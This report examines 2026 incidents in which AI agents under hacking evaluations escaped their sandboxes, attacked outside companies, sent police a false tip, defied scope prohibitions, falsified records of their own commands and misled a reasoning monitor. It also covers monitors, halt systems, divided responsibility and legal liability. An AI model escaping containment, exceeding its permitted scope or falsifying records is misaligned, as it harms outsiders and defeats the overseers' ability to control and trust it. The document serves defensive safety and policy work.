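Some tests will still need the live internet, for example to see how an agent handles websites that change or contain hostile content. *AI Security Incident Case*, from the security company NSFOCUS, recommends opening access only when the task requires it, limiting it to an allowlist and monitoring it in real time. It also advises evaluators to weaken cyber classifiers gradually instead of switching them off. That would protect outsiders somewhat, but evaluators would again be unsure whether a low score reflects the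 model or the filter. Restricting the network avoids this problem.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident and resumed most of its testing around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By then it had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs tests. OpenAI promised in August to review how it assesses outside testers' requests for internet access.

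Supervising an agent that is allowed online is harder than guarding a sealed sandbox. In August, Anthropic described a classifier that intervenes when a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. When the evaluator has granted access, being online no longer indicates a problem, so the monitor has to check that each action is within the scope of the test. It has to do this before the action takes effect, because a single request is enough to send the police a false tip.

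## Checking isolation before a run and monitoring it during the run

In August 2026, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to rules for those tests. The rules include a network check before the test and a monitor that halts a run when the agent leaves its scope. Anthropic follows the same rules in its own tests, and outside cyber evaluations have resumed under them. Customers who use released models with the classifiers on are exempt.

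### Testing the connections

Under the rules, a cyber evaluation runs by default in a hardened sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model's API. The API keys stay outside the sandbox. The evaluator has to verify this configuration before every evaluation.

Anthropic does not prescribe a method. For the Tallow Reed test, the evaluator could run a short script on the agent's workstation, with the agent's permissions and the disk image that the real runs will use. The script would try to load a public web page, contact an outside IP address, look up an outside domain name, and reach the internet through each permitted service. All of these should fail. The script should also try the connections the test needs, such as the one from the workstation to the web server, and those should succeed. Without this second check, the evaluator couldn't tell a broken script from a sealed network.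 The two target servers need the same checks, since the agent may take them over.

Checking web access alone is not enough, as OpenAI found on 20 September. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) describes a training task in which OpenAI had routed an agent's web traffic to a stored copy of the web. The agent found a gap in the filter on name lookups and reached a public chatbot. A script that only tried to load live web pages would probably have missed the gap.

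### Letting the model look for a way out

A script tests only the routes its author thought of, so Anthropic also wants the model under test to look for others. The model first reads the sandbox's configuration to find weaknesses, then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. A person closely supervises the test, which runs without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. Anthropic advises probing at length because the evaluation may involve thousands of runs.

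The outer sandbox protects outsiders, but it also makes a leak harder to notice, because an agent that gets out of the inner sandbox still can't reach the internet. An evaluator could put a dummy server in the outer sandbox to stand in for the internet. If the agent reaches that server, the inner sandbox has a leak.

OpenAI has done this kind of probing on a large scale, using its strongest models to attack the environments where it trains and tests models. In October, it reported that the models had found escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. OpenAI had begun its redesign three months earlier, so this is good evidence that probing finds weaknesses. It also suggests that one round of probing that finds nothing is only weak reassurance. Probing also depends on the model reporting what it finds, which is one reason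 to have a person watching.

### Checking that the task can be solved

Anthropic's rules require evaluators to confirm that every challenge is solvable in principle, because an agent that cannot complete its task often looks for another way. AISI is adding checks that its tasks are solvable by the intended route. The obvious method is to run a reference solution, in which a person or script retrieves the flag in a fresh copy of the environment before any agent starts. Evaluators can still include tasks that no model has solved if someone has shown that a solution exists.

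Faulty tasks are common. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use. The problems included broken tasks, misconfigurations and tasks that rewarded cheating. The share may differ for hacking tests, but one in ten is high enough to justify checking tasks before a run.

A reference solution shows only that the task worked at the start. Two of the Claude models in Irregular's environments lost their targets partway through, so the harness should keep checking that the target responds and end the run if it does not.

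### How much a clean trial shows

Suppose all the checks pass and the evaluator completes a trial of 1,000 runs without a break-in. Anthropic's first review found six harmful runs in 141,006, a rate *p* of about 1 in 23,500. If runs are independent, the chance of at least one harmful run in *n* runs is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At Anthropic's rate, a trial of 1,000 runs would miss the problem about 96% of the time, and an evaluation of 10,000 runs would have about a 35% chance of harming someone.

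If a trial of *n* runs has no failures, the upper 95% bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. This bound is the rate *p* at which *n* clean runs in a row would have a 5% chance of happening, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Solving for *p* gives about 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 clean runs, the true rate could still be 1 in 333, which would mean about 30 harmful runs in the next 10,000. To show that the rate is below 1 in 23,500, the evaluator would need about 70,500 clean runs.

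Even these figures are too optimistic, because runs that share a setup are not independent. For example, an evaluator might build 100 environments and run each one 1,000 times. If one environment has an open connection and four of its runs end in a break-in, the average rate is 1 in 25,000, close to Anthropic's. The formula gives each environment about a 4% chance of at least one break-in, but only 1% of the environments have any. A thousand clean runs in a sealed environment provide almost no information about the open one. The evaluator would learn more by checking the connection once in each environment, which takes 100 checks instead of 100,000 runs.

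Anthropic's data look similar, since four of the six runs involved attacks on the same company in the same evaluation. Agents can also link runs by sharing their discoveries, as OpenAI's did through the package proxy.

One model's rate of going out of scope also doesn't reliably predict another's. In AISI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol went out of scope in one of 35 runs. At that rate, Mythos 5 would have done so in about one of its 43 runs, but it did so in nine. This is a good reason to have the model being tested probe the sandbox, as Anthropic asks, rather than rely on an older model's failure to escape.

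### Telling the model where it may go

Anthropic's rules require every prompt to state the targets, the permitted actions and the network boundaries. The evaluator must phrase the boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the system's access, such as "You do not have internet access".

The two sentences have the same effect while the network is sealed. If someone has left it open, the second sentence is false, and the prompt contains no instruction for what the agent should do next. The agent can obey the first sentence without working out whether the internet it has found is real.

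Forbidding internet access in the prompt also makes monitoring simpler, because any visit to an outside website is then a violation. If the prompt only states that there is no internet, an agent that opens an outside website has not broken any rule, and the monitor has to judge whether the visit was harmful.

For Tallow Reed, the prompt might tell the agent to attack only the web server and the file server, to stay off the internet even if it finds an open connection, and to stop and report if a target stops responding. AISI gave its agents no such limits on internet use in July, explaining that the need for them had not been clear with models that had received alignment training. The agent may still disobey, as Mythos 5 sometimes did in AISI's later replays when it attacked despite a direct prohibition.

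### Watching the run

Evaluators also have to monitor the model's thinking, actions and network activity continuously. The monitor can be another AI model or a set of fixed rules, but it has to be given the scope of the test. When a run goes outside that scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the run. If a test of an unreleased model needs internet access, Anthropic first works with the evaluator to check whether they can reliably detect and stop runs that go out of scope.

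Before the summer, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI focused its monitoring on evaluations. Anthropic monitored its staff's coding agents, but for evaluations it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It concedes that its security work in the spring missed evaluations, and "third-party evaluations above all". OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated on the models its own staff used and on its most advanced training runs, because it considered those the highest risk. As a result, some agents instructed to hack were supervised less closely than agents writing ordinary software.

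The delays in the 2026 cases varied enormously:

| Failure | Time before the tester noticed | Who or what noticed first |
|---|---|---|
| Agents get online through OpenAI's package proxy, 26 May | Little or none | An internal OpenAI team |
| Agents take control of the proxy, 26 June | One day | An OpenAI security tool |
| Agents get online again on 8 July, then attack Hugging Face | 12 days to link the attack to OpenAI's agents | Hugging Face |
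| Claude models break into real systems from Irregular's environments, from January | Up to about seven months | Anthropic, searching old transcripts after OpenAI's disclosure |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends the police a false tip, 18 July | 72 days | Anthropic, in its logs |
| Agents in AISI's test target outsiders, from 25 July | Three days | AISI's general security monitoring |
| An agent in OpenAI's training reaches a chatbot, 20 September | 15 minutes at most | OpenAI's monitoring system |

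The September time comes from TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). By then OpenAI had expanded its monitoring of agents. The earlier discoveries came from general security tools, old records, a victim, or staff who happened to see something. In both May and June, OpenAI knew of problems within about a day, but agents kept their access because nobody stopped them.

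OpenAI's newer monitoring works in stages. Simple detectors read the model's internal activity as it produces each token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more computing power and examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting something. If the alert is for a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff then have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

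Catching the problem within an hour would have been fast enough to limit the attack on Hugging Face, where agents took nearly 13 hours to spread through the company's servers, but it would be far too slow to stop a false tip to the police. Anthropic's new classifier blocks such fast actions before they run, then ends the task and alerts a person.

### What the monitors caught and missed

Anthropic tested several of its monitors on its own incidents and reports that the new blocking monitors catch such behaviour reliably. The classifiers in Claude Code's auto mode, which block dangerous actions when the agent is working without a person's approval, would have stopped two of the three main incidents. Monitors that read the model's written reasoning after the fact caught the other incidents but missed the one Anthropic considers most worrying, which involved Mythos 5. The model's reasoning had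 led the monitor, too, to classify the environment as simulated.

The miss is an example of two controls failing for the same reason. A monitor that relies on the agent's explanation is most likely to fail when the explanation is biased, which is also when the agent is most likely to do harm. A rule that compares each destination with a list of permitted ones does not depend on the explanation, but it can't judge whether an action at a permitted site is harmful, so an evaluator needs both the rule and the monitor. The good result for the blocking monitors also deserves some caution, because Anthropic began building them after finding the first three incidents.

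Monitors can also raise too many false alarms. If a monitor had caught all six harmful runs among the 141,006 and wrongly flagged just 1% of the rest, reviewers would have received about 1,416 alerts, of which one in 236 was real. The first pass of Anthropic's wider transcript search flagged about 2% of transcripts, far too many for people to read. People who see mostly false alarms may start to dismiss real ones. Anthropic found that reviewers of its training environments had done this, which left faulty environments in use for too long. OpenAI's rule that staff should pause when they are unsure is a sensible defence, although it will also interrupt a lot of harmless work.

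METR's October 2026 review was more critical of Anthropic's monitoring. It assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and it called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think that the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders cannot evaluate those examples. The review is also less informative about the blocking monitors that Anthropic has introduced since July.

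### Stopping the run

On 20 September, OpenAI detected the agent's internet access quickly but was slow to stop it. A person acknowledged the alert three minutes after it arrived, according to TechSpot. The automatic shutdown did not work, and someone stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours later.

OpenAI had written a safety case for this training, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risks were acceptable. As IANS quotes it, the argument relied on the assumptions that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Monitoring did detect the successful attempt, but detection protects outsiders only if the run then stops, and OpenAI's summary of the argument does not mention stopping the run.

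OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October while it confirmed the repair and tested the system further. It decided not to resume training the model involved and planned a new run with additional alignment work. During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI says it is still working towards safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

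Campbell (2026) reported on 23 October, in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, that OpenAI's frontier models no longer get live internet access during training. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out its safeguards from training to release. According to 日本時事新聞's report on it, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a training job now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. This rule is practical because the ban leaves training jobs with no legitimate reason to be online.

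OpenAI also built a central halt system that, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*, stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The Chinese news report *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (凤凰网, 2026) explains that when a monitor decides a job should stop, it sends the job's identifier to Control Room. The next time the job requests model output, the servers that run the model check its permission and refuse. The delay can reach 35 seconds because the servers briefly rely on a stored copy of the permissions. OpenAI is trying to remove this delay.

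If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the servers refuse all requests until it works again. In September, a fault in the shutdown left the agent running. With Control Room, a fault should stop the agent, with the drawback of halting other frontier research too.

A central system also makes it harder to overlook a copy of a model. By 23 July, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down all work that used the research model's family. On 29 July, OpenAI found another version still running.

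The 35 seconds begin when a person or an automated monitor decides to stop the job. In September, a working halt system would have cut the agent's time online after the first sign of trouble from nearly three hours to about 19 minutes, most of it spent waiting for the alert. Programs that the agent has already started can keep running on the workstation or on someone else's server after the model's output stops, so the evaluator also has to disconnect the machines, as AISI did in July.

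Evaluators who use Inspect can stop a test from a second terminal with the commands listed in AISI's *Control Channel*. The ordinary pause command stops new work from starting, but runs already in progress continue unless the operator adds an option to hold them. The "drain" command lets current runs finish. Pausing without that option, or draining, would leave an attacking agent running, so staff should practise using the cancel command.

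### Keeping the records

Anthropic's rules for partners do not require them to keep records, even though Anthropic's own investigation depended on records. It could find the January incident in August only because it still had the transcript.

Evaluators normally delete a test's machines after each run, but doing so after an incident would destroy evidence. It is better to disconnect a machine and copy its disk before rebuilding it. On 5 July, OpenAI preserved the storage of its compromised package proxy when it took the proxy offline. Two weeks later, credentials in files that responders had saved from an outside account helped link OpenAI's investigation to Hugging Face's.

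A useful record includes the full transcript, the prompt, the network settings and a log of outside connections. The evaluator should store it during the run, somewhere the agent cannot write to, since some of OpenAI's agents falsified records of their own commands. Keeping the exact version of the model also helps, because investigators need it to replay a run with altered evidence. OpenAI moved the versions of its research model into restricted storage and removed the available copies from their original locations.

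Some records exist only in the harness's memory until it saves them. Inspect, for example, can delay writing the results of completed runs to its log, but AISI provides a command that writes them immediately. The operator should run this command as soon as the agent has stopped, before shutting down the harness.

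## How responsibility is divided among developer, evaluator and suppliers

Before asking who is legally liable when a test harms an outsider, it helps to know who was responsible for jobs such as checking connections, watching runs and keeping records. The table covers eight jobs in three of the 2026 cases. It draws on the organisations' public statements, and "unknown" means that none of the organisations has explained the point.

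| Job | OpenAI's internal test | Anthropic's tests in Irregular's environments | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the network setting | OpenAI | Unknown; the two companies misunderstood each other | AISI |
| Build the environment | OpenAI, with JFrog's package service | Irregular | AISI |
| Verify the isolation | OpenAI | Unknown; neither company noticed the open connection | AISI, for the barrier around its own systems; it had opened the internet on purpose |
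| Write the scope | OpenAI; exact prompt unpublished | Anthropic wrote the prompt; Irregular chose the imaginary company whose name matched a real one | AISI |
| Monitor the runs | OpenAI | Anthropic, mostly by sampling transcripts afterwards; Irregular's part unknown | AISI, through general security monitoring |
| Order a stop | OpenAI | Anthropic; whether Irregular could also do so is unknown | AISI |
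| Patch software | JFrog wrote the fixes; OpenAI had to install them | Unknown, but no sandbox flaw played a part | AISI, but no sandbox flaw played a part |
| Notify outsiders | OpenAI, after Hugging Face had found the break-in | Anthropic | AISI, partly with GitHub |

OpenAI and AISI each did nearly every job themselves and their tests still went wrong, so confusion between companies cannot explain every failure. Jobs can also be left undone within one organisation. For example, one OpenAI team discovered the message board in May, but the response in July did not draw on that discovery.

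In the Irregular case, the unknowns include who was responsible for the two most important jobs, choosing the network setting and verifying it. Anthropic lists measures "on both our side and our partner's" that could have prevented the incidents, such as checking every route to the internet beforehand, so either company could have verified the setting.

Outsiders had no assigned role, but Hugging Face did part of the monitoring by finding the intrusion itself. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that in both the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, the company that caused the incident also held the main record of it. An outsider therefore depends on the tester to search those records and notify it. The firm also says that the affected companies in both cases failed to identify the activity themselves, which is wrong about Hugging Face.

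An outsider may also want more than a notification. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, asked OpenAI to release the details of the attack for others to study, and asked for $100 million worth of computing resources to help build cyber defences.

### Rules of engagement for human testers

Companies have long paid specialists to attack their systems and find weaknesses, a practice called penetration testing. Before the work starts, both sides agree on and sign written rules of engagement. The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (SP 800-115, 2008), from the American standards agency NIST, includes a template. The rules authorise the testers to carry out defined activities without asking permission each time. They list the systems the testers may attack, the systems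 they must leave alone, the schedule, and the people to call in an emergency. They also cover when to stop, what to do if the test damages something, and how to handle any data the testers obtain.

Much of this would work for an AI test. The Tallow Reed rules would list the three machines and the permitted connections, name someone at the evaluator who can disconnect everything at night, and require the test to halt if a target stops responding. In the Irregular case, a signed statement of whether the machines had internet access would probably have exposed the misunderstanding before the first run.

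However, the signatures don't protect strangers whose systems the agent might reach. In a penetration test, the client owns the targets and hires the attacker, so its written permission makes the attack acceptable. In an outside AI evaluation, the developer supplies the attacker and the evaluator usually owns the targets. Nobody needs permission to attack Tallow Reed's simulated server. The permission that matters would have to come from the strangers, and nobody has asked them for it.

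The rules also depend on a tester who has read them, will phone when unsure, and could lose a job for ignoring them. An agent has only the information in its prompt and environment, and Mythos 5 sometimes disregarded even a direct prohibition. Each rule therefore needs a control that enforces it. Agents also need an equivalent of the emergency contact, such as a working quit command, which the early version of Opus 4.6 lacked in January.

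Human testers often tell the client which network addresses they will attack from, so that its defenders can recognise the test. AI developers could publish the outgoing addresses of their test systems, along with a contact who can be reached at any hour. This would help an outsider whom an agent attacks directly, but it would have helped Hugging Face less, because OpenAI's agents worked partly through other companies' services.

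### The shared-responsibility model of cloud computing

Cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services publish a shared-responsibility model, which divides security work between provider and customer. The provider secures the buildings, the physical computers and the software that divides them into virtual machines. The customer secures what it puts in the cloud, including its data, passwords and network rules. The division depends on the service. A customer who rents a bare virtual machine has to update its operating system, whereas the provider does this for a ready-made email service.

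This division describes the relationship between OpenAI and JFrog well. OpenAI hosted its own copy of the package service, so it was responsible for installing fixes and restricting connections. If JFrog had hosted the service, it would have done more of that work. A similar published division would suit Irregular, which had at least four developers as clients and played different roles for them. Each client could have looked up whether it was responsible for closing the internet connection.

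OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026) applied the same principle to regulation. It proposed that governments require AI developers, companies that host models, companies that offer them to the public, and users to secure the systems they control. An outside evaluator presumably counts as a user, but a firm that builds test environments does not clearly fit any of the four groups.

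The cloud model works partly because customers who leave a setting open mostly endanger their own data, which gives them a reason to check. Evaluators have less reason to check, because a sandbox left open endangers strangers.

Dividing the jobs also doesn't guarantee that the parts will be safe together, even if each passes its own review. Anthropic's prompt would have been true on a sealed network, and Irregular's machines could have been suitable for a test that needed the internet, but the combination would still be dangerous. Someone has to check the finished test with the prompt, network and model that will actually run together.

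The way cloud computing divides responsibility doesn't account for a program that looks for ways out of its environment. A cloud customer can usually correct its own software, but an evaluator can't retrain a developer's model, so it has to contain the effects of tendencies that only the developer can remove.

### Who should answer for a failure

The case for holding the developer responsible for everything is that it made the model, decides who may use the model without its filters, and knows the most about how the model behaves. The developer can also set conditions for everyone else, as Anthropic did with its August rules for partners. An outsider would have one company to approach and would not need to work out who configured a firewall.

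But the developer may have little control over the test. In its test, AISI opened the connection, wrote the prompt and chose the monitoring. If Anthropic were responsible for all of these decisions, it would reasonably want to approve them, which would make the test less independent. AISI would also have less reason to be careful.

Another view holds that whoever controls the network should be responsible, because that organisation can close the connection most easily. This fits the OpenAI and AISI cases, and it would have been efficient with Irregular, where one correction fixed the problem for several clients. It works less well when the danger depends on the model, because the developer may be the first to learn that a new model is more reckless. Anthropic notes that it had already described its models' biased reasoning and recklessness in system cards, the documents it publishes about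 each model's abilities and behaviour. It is not publicly known whether AISI took those descriptions into account or whether Anthropic warned it more directly.

Responsibility could also be joint, since several different jobs, done properly, would each have prevented the harm. The risk is that each party relies on the other. Suppose a company that knows it alone must check the connection does so before 90% of tests, so that 10% go unchecked. If two companies share the job and each checks only 60% of the time, independently, then 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% go unchecked. Let *p* be how often a sole owner checks and *q* how often each of two would. Sharing is better only if:

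(1 − q)² < 1 − p

With *p* at 90%, *q* has to be above about 68% for two companies to be safer than one. It can fall below that if each company assumes the other has checked.

In July, Anthropic wrote that "we're approaching the fixes as if the responsibility were ours alone." It was committing to fix its own work without waiting for Irregular, which is useful. It was not accepting all the blame. The words "as if" imply that others share the responsibility, and the same sentence begins by stating that many factors contributed. Anthropic also did not promise to compensate anyone or settle who should have checked the connection.

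Anthropic linked this approach to a "blameless postmortem culture". In a blameless postmortem, engineers look for the conditions that made a mistake possible and do not punish the person who made it, so that people report mistakes honestly. This works well inside a company, which bears the cost whoever was at fault. When two companies are involved, fault also determines which one has to change and which has to pay, and an outsider whose database was damaged needs to know who is responsible.

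Anthropic shared more of the subsequent work with other organisations than its statement suggests. It added its own controls and promised closer checks on its suppliers, but its August rules also made outside evaluators responsible for verifying the sandbox and monitoring the run. That is sensible for tests on the evaluators' machines. It would be better to give each job one named owner and have someone from the other organisation confirm the most important ones, starting with the network check. The organisation that controls the network would be responsible for its settings, and the developer would be responsible for warning the evaluator about the model and deciding whether to supply it.

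### Who may approve a test and who may stop it

Making a company responsible for a task leaves open who inside it makes the decisions. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of leaders from across the company recommends safeguards for dangerous models, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The process focuses on releasing models. It requires safeguards during development only for a model whose dangerous abilities reach the Critical level.

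OpenAI first rated a model Critical for cybersecurity on 1 September 2026 (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*), about seven weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The requirement for safeguards during development therefore did not yet apply to hacking ability when the attack took place. The requirement is also circular, because OpenAI needs hacking tests to find out whether a model is Critical, so the first tests happen before the requirement applies. A developer can avoid this by treating any model that *might* be Critical as Critical until the tests are over.

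OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, leaves a similar gap. It covers models that the company has released and, in some cases, models used inside the company that might get around human oversight, but it does not make clear whether a research model being tested is included.

OpenAI changed its approach in August. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the company considered its original framework, mostly written in 2023, obsolete for models that can hack on their own. Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research, said OpenAI now had requirements for safe development that vary with the level of risk.

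Risky tests should need approval from someone senior enough to refuse a test that colleagues want, but the operators should be able to stop a test themselves. *Securing AI testing environments*, published by the Australian Signals Directorate in November 2026, is addressed mainly to the senior leaders who authorise hacking tests, such as chief information security officers. It also recommends that operators be able to isolate systems or stop testing, and that organisations rehearse an emergency shutdown.

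A simple calculation supports giving operators that power. If *P* is the chance that an alert is real, *H* the harm to outsiders if the run continues, and *C* the cost of stopping, then an operator should stop when:

P × H > C

Suppose a break-in would do $5 million of harm. If pausing the whole evaluation would cost $50,000, pausing is worthwhile when the chance of a real problem is above 1%. Stopping one suspicious run might cost only $500, so a chance above 0.01% would be enough. An operator should therefore be free to stop a single run on very weak evidence, but restarting it should require someone more senior.

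The person deciding whether to stop a test run sees the disruption from stopping much more clearly than the possible harm from continuing. Colleagues lose their results and complain, while the possible victim is a stranger who may never appear. This may have influenced the OpenAI staff who advised letting the run continue on 27 June.

AISI's staff stopped their test quickly in July and, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, briefed the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and other authorities later that day. The weak point was approval, because AISI still relied on a judgement about older models. AISI has since changed how it decides on risks during evaluations, with support from the centre.

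### Safety cases and review gates

A safety case makes the approver's job more concrete. Its writer starts with a broad claim, divides it into narrower ones, and gives evidence for each. For Tallow Reed, the broad claim might be that no run will harm an outsider. The narrower claims could be that the agent can't reach the internet, that a monitor would detect it within a minute if it did, and that a halt would take effect before the agent could attack anything. The evidence would be the results of the connection script, a drill with a dummy server, and a timed shutdown.

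Each claim needs an owner who can show that it is still true on the day of the test. A reviewer can then see which claims have no owner or no evidence. OpenAI's September safety case apparently lacked the third claim.

OpenAI acknowledges that rigorous safety cases are harder to write for AI than for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that nobody predicted. Its first guidelines therefore cover daily operations and incident investigations as well as technical safeguards. In the nuclear industry, an operator usually has to convince an outside regulator, whereas a developer that judges its own safety case has a commercial reason to find it convincing.

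OpenAI also uses review gates, where someone must approve a model before it moves to the next stage. In November, the company described three stages: research, use by its own staff, and release to the public. During research, the main protection is a sandbox. OpenAI tests the model's alignment before staff can use it and monitors it closely afterwards. For public release, the company adds further protections against misuse.

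Each high-risk test needs its own approval. A review between development stages would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because most of the agents ran on a model that was still in research. Hacking tests have to happen before the first review because they provide some of the evidence for it.

### What the division asks of outside evaluators

Under Anthropic's August rules, much of the new work falls on whoever runs the test. Anthropic did not say when it published the rules who would pay for this work. Evaluators may also be short of time, since a single day of probing the sandbox would use between a third and a half of Irregular's usual 48 to 72 hours. An evaluator that checks less can therefore offer a faster and cheaper test. To avoid rewarding this, developers could start the test period after the checks, or pay for the checks separately from the results.

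Evaluators also need information that developers may not want to share. To decide how strong a sandbox must be, an evaluator has to know what the model did in earlier tests, including failures that are not yet public. AISI cannot demand this information because, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, it has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI offers to help the industry develop good practice that could later inform formal standards, but does not ask to impose rules on developers.

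This dependence makes it awkward for an evaluator to refuse a test when the developer has given it too little information. It also gives the developer much power over outside scrutiny. Anthropic had good reasons to pause outside hacking tests of its unreleased models over the summer, but a developer could use the same power to end a test that was going badly for it. An agreement could let the developer halt a run for safety reasons, but require it to record the reason and allow the evaluator to publish that the run was halted.

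Having the evaluator work inside the developer is one way to simplify the division of responsibility. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. They work on site in a secure environment. When the developer hosts the work, it clearly controls the network, and the assessors are responsible for their findings.

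The drawback is that the assessors then depend on OpenAI for their workplace as well as their access. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes a similar trade-off in auditing, where keeping the work in-house exposes less confidential information but raises more doubts about independence. OpenAI's arrangements include cooling-off periods and procedures for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. The assessors' independence will depend largely on whether they can publish a finding that OpenAI disputes.

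There are few experienced evaluators, even outside the developers. METR has investigated OpenAI's agents and agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents, and AISI said in August that it intended to have METR review its own incidents. METR also relies on OpenAI and Anthropic for access to models, and runs its tests on a platform built on AISI's software. The organisation most often asked to judge these failures therefore has working ties to all three organisations it would be judging, though these ties do not make its findings wrong.

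## Criminal and civil liability for harm to outsiders

How the work of a test is divided does not determine who must compensate an outsider harmed by an agent, or whether anyone has committed a crime. Hacking offences depend on what a person meant to do, and the people who ran the 2026 tests meant to attack machines set up for the purpose. Negligence fits these cases better because it depends on whether they took reasonable care, although an outsider who lost only money may recover nothing. No court has yet ruled on these questions for an AI test, though California's suit against OpenAI may produce the first decision.

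### What the hacking laws require

The main US statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (18 U.S.C. § 1030). It covers any computer used in interstate or foreign commerce, which includes almost every computer on the internet, even abroad. The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 applies if either the accused or the target computer was in the UK. A test run in London that reaches an American server can therefore fall under both acts.

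Authorisation is the easy part, because none of the outsiders had agreed to an attack. The hard part is the state of mind that a prosecutor has to prove:

| Offence | State of mind about the entry or act | State of mind about the harm |
|---|---|---|
| US, obtaining information: (a)(2) | Intentional access without authorisation | None, but the person must obtain information |
| US, damage by sending code or commands: (a)(5)(A) | Knowingly causes the transmission | Intends the damage |
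| US, reckless damage: (a)(5)(B) | Intentional access without authorisation | Reckless |
| US, other damage: (a)(5)(C) | Intentional access without authorisation | None, but the access must cause damage and loss |
| UK, unauthorised access: section 1 | Intends the access and knows that it is unauthorised | None |
| UK, impairing a computer: section 3 | Knows that the act is unauthorised | Intends the impairment or is reckless about it |

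In both countries, recklessness can be enough for the harm but not for the entry.

American law defines damage only as harm to the integrity or availability of data and systems, so copying a file does not count. Much of what the agents did at Hugging Face was copying, which better fits the offence of obtaining information. Claude Opus 4.7 deleted an account and continued until a company's server stopped responding. Both the deletion and the outage would count as damage.

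### Why an unintended intrusion fits badly

*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) argues that a company could commit the reckless-damage offence by switching off a capable model's safeguards while leaving it connected to outside networks. Doing so may well be reckless, but the offence also requires intentional access, and the paper does not explain who intended the access.

They rely on two cases. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a student whose self-copying program had spread across university and military computers and done more damage than he expected. Prosecutors had to prove only that he intended the access, not the damage, and he had written the program to get into computers he had no permission to use. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a judge let a car owner proceed with a claim that a remote software update, which Porsche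 had chosen to send to its customers' cars, had damaged the car's system. Both defendants aimed their software at the kind of computer it harmed, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic aimed theirs at practice targets.

The agent's own aims do not substitute for a person's intent. In August 2026, a federal appeals court ruled in a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity, whose shopping assistant Amazon wanted to keep off its site. The court called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The judges thought that the shoppers, rather than Perplexity, had accessed Amazon, partly because the assistant worked through the shopper's own device (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026, *Who's Really at the Keyboard?*) and the shopper's browser contacted Amazon directly (Ropes & Gray,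 2026, *Tool or Intruder*).

An AI test involves no shopper, and the evaluator's machines contact the outsider, so a prosecutor could use the ruling to argue that the evaluator is the person who gained access. The prosecutor would still have to prove intent, because the evaluator wanted the agent to attack a simulation, whereas the shopper wanted the assistant to open Amazon itself. The court also limited its decision to the facts before it and left tort claims open.

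A human employee who broke into Hugging Face to help with a company project would probably commit a crime, and under US law the company could also be criminally liable. In KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, said that people would call it cyber-espionage if a foreign state had done the same thing deliberately. Many of OpenAI's agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but no statute attributes a model's reasoning to the company that runs it.

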